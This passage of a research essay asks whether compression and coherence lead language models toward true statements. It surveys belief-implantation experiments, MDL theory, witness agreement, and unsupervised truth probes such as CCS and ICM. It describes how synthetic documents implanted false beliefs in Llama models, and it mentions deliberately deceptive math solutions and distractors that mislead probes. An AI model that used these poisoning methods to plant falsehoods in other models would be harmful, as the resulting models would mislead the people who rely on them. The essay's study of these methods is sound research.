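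As in the tests with several false rules, a model with no preference that only matched frequencies would give the original a higher probability in almost every comparison, because so many alternatives share the false half of the probability. It could therefore score far above 70%. The family share would be a fairer measure, but there are too many false paragraphs to list. The 70% may mainly reflect how poorly small models predict names.

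### Falsehoods that clash with other knowledge

Renaming avoids conflicts by changing everything at once, but false claims in real text usually change one fact and leave the rest as they were. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly training implants such claims in a model. For each of 24 false claims, they had another model write about 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages.

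The claims ranged from plausible to absurd:

- Some concerned events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
- Others concerned earlier events that could have happened but didn't, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.
- Some were technical claims that sound reasonable, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
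- A final group contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

The models came to accept most of the claims. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote code for an oven. Models usually kept such beliefs when another model disputed them over several turns. Telling the models that they had learned something false, and asking them to reason from first principles, changed their answers only slightly.

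The claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. It had apparently learned the false law while retaining the correct one.

Slocum and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to separate true statements from false ones. The classifiers identified the technical falsehoods and the claims that contradicted basic knowledge. They failed on all the claims about later events and on three of the five about earlier events, which the model represented much like real knowledge. But a classifier can also respond to other features, such as the expressions of surprise that were more common in the artificial documents, so flagging a claim as false doesn't prove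 that the model represented the claim as false.

Compression explains this pattern. A false report about a golfer conflicts with few other facts, so a model can store it with little further change, but a false law of gravity conflicts with stored facts about orbits, tides and satellites. If the law conflicts with 50 stored results and each exception takes 20 bits, the exceptions add 1,000 bits to the length of the law itself. The model could instead store both the true and false laws and use the false one only in certain contexts, which would explain why its answers supported the false law in one test and contradicted it in another.

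The features that made the training documents effective also fit this account. Documents worked better when they agreed with each other and stated the claim directly. A wider variety of documents hardly affected answers to direct questions, but made the model more likely to apply the claim to related subjects. Crediting the claims to well-known people and institutions made no difference, although earlier experiments found that models can learn to favor reliable sources. Each set of documents also came with a detailed background story that explained some of the claim's consequences, which may have reduced the number of exceptions the model needed.

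However, frequency could produce much of the same pattern. The correct law of gravity appears in far more of the original training text than a golfer's decision in 2022, so a false law contradicts more of that text. Slocum and colleagues found that implausible claims needed more documents, and that the probability the model gave a claim beforehand accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how well it took hold, on most measures. A low probability means a long code, but we can't tell from it whether the claim conflicts with many different facts or with one fact that the model has seen many times.

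The order of training matters too. These models had already learned the correct facts when they were trained on the false documents. A model trained on a mixed corpus learns both versions together, so it might learn the false one more easily than these models did.

A better test would separately vary how often a fact appears and how many other facts it is connected to. Einstein's birthday is well known, but little else depends on it, whereas the boiling point of an obscure chemical appears in few texts but follows from several of its other properties. Researchers could try to implant false versions of many facts of both kinds, using the same number of documents for each. The famous birthdays should be harder to overwrite if frequency protects a fact, and the obscure boiling points should be harder if connections do.

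## Whether a short and consistent description is a true one

Training implants a false law of gravity less firmly than a false story about a golfer, possibly because the law conflicts with more of what the model has already stored. If most falsehoods could be detected through such conflicts, a short and consistent description of a large body of text would probably be true. Theorems about ideal learners guarantee something narrower, although they seem to support this inference.

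### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Solomonoff's predictor, a weighted average of all computable predictors, never uses more bits for a text than the best two-part description of it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that this bound holds for every possible text, with no assumption about its source. The average predicts a text well whenever some computable method does.

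If the text comes from a computable random process, the bound implies that the predictor's probabilities converge, with probability 1, to those of the process. For example, if a program for the process takes 1,000 bits, the predictor's expected waste is at most 1,000 bits in total, however long the text is, so the expected waste can exceed 0.1 bits on at most 10,000 items.

Barron and Cover proved a similar result for two-part codes in *Minimum Complexity Density Estimation* (1991). Each model on a list of candidates is assigned a code length. If the data are independent draws from one of the candidates, then with probability 1 the two-part code eventually selects that candidate and never switches away. A wrong candidate may have a shorter description, but it needs more bits per item on average to encode the data, so its total code length becomes longer once there is enough data.

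In both theorems, the learner finds the process that generates the text. As Krestnikov puts it, "models compress text, not reality". On the evenly divided pages about Australia's capital, the learner matches the frequency of each answer, which describes the pages accurately but doesn't establish which city is the capital.

A defender of the compression explanation can reply that text depends on reality. Tide tables, ships' logs and holiday diaries come from people who never met, yet the same facts about the moon help predict all of them. Mistakes also have causes that a good description could include, such as the tendency to assume that a country's largest city is its capital. The shortest description of a large corpus might therefore contain an accurate model of the world and a separate model of how writers go wrong.

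This reply gives a reason to expect true rules somewhere in the description, but no reason to expect the learner to prefer them when it predicts text, because an accurate model of writers also predicts their mistakes. The reply also fails for facts that leave no other trace in the corpus. If every source repeats the same false birthday, the rest of the corpus has no evidence against it.

### Short in which language?

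A rule's length depends on the language used to describe it. Most programming languages have a built-in instruction for addition. If a language's instruction always gave a sum that was one too high, a program for correct addition would have to call the instruction and then subtract one, so the true rule would be longer than the false one.

The usual answer is that enough data will outweigh the constant difference in description length between any two languages. Sterkenburg notes that this constant has no upper limit, because for any string one can choose two languages whose description lengths differ by as much as one likes. More data may also not help if the corpus is contradictory. If a true rule and a false rule each account for half the answers, adding data in the same proportion favors neither, and which rule is shorter depends only on the language.

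Sterkenburg also argues that Solomonoff's predictor would be reliable even without a preference for simplicity, because the convergence proof requires only that every computable process has a weight above zero. A smaller weight may make the predictor waste more bits before it converges, but it still converges. Mathematicians can also define the same class of predictors without giving short programs any special role. The theorem therefore provides little support for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

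An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor can converge on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs it and always outputs the binary digit the predictor considers less likely. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor never gives the next digit a probability above 50%. Advocates often treat Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal that practical learners approach as they gain computing power, but its appeal is that it converges on every computable sequence, which no computable approximation can do.

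Neth concludes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that the two standard defenses of Solomonoff prediction are incompatible. Proponents answer the worry that it depends on the choice of language by appealing to long-run convergence, and the worry that it can't be computed by appealing to approximations. But no computable approximation converges in the way the first defense requires.

A better reply is that a neural network's design and training fix its "language" by determining which functions it learns easily. Mingard and colleagues found that the functions favored by random parameters also have short descriptions under an ordinary compression algorithm. Sterkenburg regards that finding as interesting but only a starting point, since any such bias suits some data and not others. The bias favors whichever is easier to compute, so it does harm when the popular mistake is easier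 than the truth.

### When every candidate is wrong

Barron and Cover's guarantee applies when the true process is on the list of candidates, or when some candidates come arbitrarily close to it. Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (2007) that without this condition, MDL can keep choosing a poor classifier no matter how much data there is, even though a better one is on the list.

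This can happen in a simplified example where 60 of every 100 yes-or-no questions are easy and 40 are hard. One good rule gets all the easy questions right and 15 of the hard ones wrong. The list also contains infinitely many guessers, numbered in order. They get the easy questions right but answer the hard ones at random, so each is wrong on about 20 of every 100 new questions.

On 100 training questions, a guesser has one chance in 2⁴⁰ of getting all 40 hard ones right, so we can expect one of the first 2⁴⁰ guessers to do it. Writing that guesser's number takes about 40 bits, and the guesser makes no errors that need encoding. The good rule takes only a few bits to name, but encoding its 15 errors takes about 61 bits if the code treats an error as equally likely on every question, so MDL selects the lucky guesser. With 1,000 questions the totals are about 400 and 610 bits, so more data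 doesn't help.

The mistake is to assume that errors are spread evenly, when they occur only on hard questions. A code with separate error rates for the two kinds of question would encode the good rule's errors in about 38 bits, and minimum description length would then select the good rule. One remedy is therefore to make the list of candidates more flexible. Another, which Grünwald developed in later work, is to give the data less weight relative to the length of the model. In the example, halving the number of bits counted for errors is just enough, because the good rule then takes about 30.5 bits per 100 questions and the best guesser about 31.

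A network with enough capacity to memorize its training data has a supply of functions that fit by luck, comparable to the endless list of guessers. The lucky guesser also gives a shorter description of the data than the good rule does, so among these candidates, the one that gives the shortest description is not the most accurate on new questions.

The founders of MDL didn't claim that a short description must be true. Rissanen held that data need not have a true distribution, and that the aim is to extract whatever regularities a chosen family of models can express. Grünwald doesn't assume a true model either, but he treats statistical consistency as a useful check, since a sound method should find the true model if one exists. Anyone who uses MDL to explain why language models favor true statements therefore needs a separate argument linking regularity to truth.

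### Agreement among witnesses

Philosophers have looked to agreement for a link between consistency and truth. In 1946, C. I. Lewis argued that when witnesses who are each fairly unreliable independently tell the same story, their agreement makes the story probable, because people who make things up separately are unlikely to make up the same thing.

Suppose a question has one correct answer and m wrong ones, all equally likely beforehand. Each witness gives the correct answer with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, independently of the others. If k witnesses all give the same answer, the probability that it is correct is

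rᵏ / (rᵏ + m · ((1 − r)/m)ᵏ)

The witnesses in the table are right only 30% of the time. In the first case there are 12 wrong answers, the average in Krestnikov's first corpus. In the second, every mistaken witness applies the same false rule, so there is only one wrong answer (m = 1). In the third, the later witnesses repeat what the first one said.

| Witnesses who agree | Correct if errors are scattered (%) | Correct if errors follow one false rule (%) | Correct if later witnesses copy the first (%) |
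|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 69 | 16 | 30 |
| 3 | 92 | 7 | 30 |
| 4 | 98 | 3 | 30 |

Random errors in a corpus resemble the scattered mistakes of independent witnesses, and coherent errors resemble the mistakes of witnesses who all follow the same false rule. Suppose a corpus has one wrong answer for every correct one (r = 0.5). If the errors are scattered, an answer that two witnesses agree on is 92% likely to be correct. If the errors follow one false rule, the answer is only 50% likely to be correct, however many witnesses agree.

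Agreement is also no evidence of truth unless the witnesses know something about the answer. If they choose at random among all 13 answers, r is 1/13, and the formula gives 1/13 for any number of witnesses. Olsson argued in *Against Coherence* (2005) that coherence can't create credibility when the individual reports have none. Bovens and Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no measure of coherence can guarantee that, other things being equal, the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable.

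A defender of coherence can answer that there are often so many possible falsehoods that independent sources are unlikely to agree on the same one. Two people who report the same ten-digit number almost certainly didn't invent it separately. But they may have copied it from the same place, and web pages copy each other constantly.

The witness argument also differs from language modeling because training rewards a model for predicting what the next witness will say, not for judging who is right. After four independent witnesses have agreed, their answer is 98% likely to be correct, but a fifth witness will still be right only 30% of the time, so the best prediction of what the fifth will say gives that answer a probability of about 30%. The argument therefore can't explain the preference that Krestnikov measured, but it is some reason to think that a model could hold enough information to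 identify the truth, and that someone might be able to extract it.

### Searching for consistent answers inside a model

Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to extract a model's latent knowledge, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's internal activations for both. It subtracts the "Yes" average from the activations for each "Yes" text, and the "No" average from those for each "No" text, so that the activations carry less information about which word ends the text. It then trains a probe, a simple classifier that converts activations into a probability that the text is true.

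The probe learns without any correct answers. If p⁺ is the probability it gives to the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability it gives to the "No" text, training minimizes

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the model is confident, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a model other than its knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

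Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy the consistency conditions perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the question. For example, the feature could be whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe that outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd, has zero loss. Consistency also can't show which of the probe's two outputs means "true". In the experiments, the researchers used the correct answers to decide.

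The theorem shows that such probes exist, but training might still tend to find the one for truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distractions to prompts that asked the language model Chinchilla whether movie reviews were positive. When each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, many of the CCS probes learned to detect the word with 100% accuracy, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. On a different task, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, but almost half the probes still learned to predict what she would say about the relevant texts.

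These results suggest that CCS finds whichever feature stands out most in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation in which taking the direction in which the paired activations differ most works 97% to 98% as well as CCS, so the consistency condition seems to contribute little.

In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito and colleagues tried to fix the method by sorting the pairs into groups with similar activations and normalizing each group separately. This should remove a feature such as "Banana" that distinguishes the groups, but it helps only if the distracting feature separates the data into groups and truth doesn't.

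### Maximizing coherence across many answers

A feature such as Alice's opinion is consistent within each question, so a stricter test would require answers to different questions to support each other. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind, internal coherence maximization (ICM). It labels a set of claims true or false by searching for the labels with the highest score:

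α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled claims) − (number of contradictions)

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability a pretrained model assigns to that label given all the other claims and their labels. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The contradictions are simple, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled true. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or changes one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape a bad start.

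Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels that ICM had found. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of CCS and of models trained on external labels. The external labels were the correct ones, except for the chatbot replies, which human annotators labeled.

| Task | Outside labels (%) | ICM (%) | CCS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school math problems | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
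| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless chatbot reply | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 79.7 | Not tested |

On TruthfulQA, the search for coherent labels found mostly correct ones rather than popular misconceptions. Accuracy alone didn't explain why these labels worked so well as examples, because models did worse when Wen and colleagues replaced the labels with randomly altered ones that were just as accurate.

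The first part of the score is closely related to a code length. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as

Σₙ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1)

The negative of this is the number of bits needed to transmit the answers with the pretrained model as the predictor. ICM instead predicts each label from all the others, not only the earlier ones. Its success is therefore some of the best evidence that a short description can lead to the truth, but the description of the labels is short relative to a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text.

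Two failures show how much depends on that model. When Wen and colleagues removed the check for contradictions on the task with chatbot replies, the search almost always gave every claim the same label. A label that never changes is the easiest to predict, so the most compressible labeling was useless. They also invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. "Prefer the poem with the word sun" is a very short rule in English, but the pretrained model doesn't associate it with good poetry.

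Qiu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to rely on the pretrained model. They prove a lower bound on the accuracy of a learner that fits some correct labels while keeping its description short. This worst-case bound is highest when the distribution used to measure description length is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available. They caution that a better worst-case guarantee may not improve results in practice, and they didn't compare their method with other ways of penalizing complexity.

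They also discuss the objection that a conspiracy theory can be coherent. They answer that most false systems contradict the text the model learned from and so get a low score. The method is therefore only as good as that text, and it gives no protection against a false system that the text supports. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the available information is enough to single out one best set of answers.

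Their own example shows how coherence can override more probable answers. In it, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while the other 70% are split among four combinations, at 17.5% each. Mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair of answers, although mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup is more popular on fries, at 35% each. In the same way, a consistent minority can be favored over a majority whose answers vary.

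In a test of deliberate deception, coherence was better than a direct judgment at telling honest solutions from deceptive ones. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and wrong solutions designed to be convincing. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. But honest solutions to related problems made each other more predictable than deceptive ones did. Qiu and colleagues note that GPT-5 wrote these deceptions on request, and that others might be harder to detect. Falsehoods that all followed one theory should also make each other more predictable.

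### Coherent answers to the wrong question

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and related methods on data designed to mislead them. In place of ICM, it used a procedure that needs less compute and reaches similar accuracy. This procedure repeatedly relabels the data, using its own previous labels as examples. In one test, the methods had to sort statements from a fact-checking website into true and false. All but one kind of method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, even though the prompt was about accuracy.

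On school math problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the two solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Unusual punctuation lowered it by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments, which have no agreed answer, as about arithmetic. Combining several probes or adding labels from an easier task helped only in some cases. In real use, people might not notice such failures, because these methods are most useful when no one has the correct answers.

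*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that coherence identifies a viewpoint rather than the truth. Mahbub, Pei and Feng asked a pretrained model how particular groups would answer survey questions and used ICM to choose the most coherent answers for each group. They then used those answers as examples to predict the group's views on other questions. For Democrats, Republicans and Independents in the United States, accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 81.0% when the examples were the groups' real majority answers. For different countries, the figures were 71.7% and 71.2%.

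Equally accurate but less coherent examples gave results about eight points lower on both surveys, so coherence helped, but only in recovering whichever outlook the prompt named. The gain over using no examples was clear for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, whose opinions are less uniform, and there was no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia.

The same search can therefore recover the views of groups that disagree. On TruthfulQA it found true answers, presumably because the pretrained model had learned a coherent pattern that separates true claims from false ones and the prompt specified truth. If a corpus contained a false system as extensive and consistent as the true one, the coherence score could not distinguish them. A single checked answer on which the two systems differ could identify the true one, but that answer would have to come from outside the corpus.
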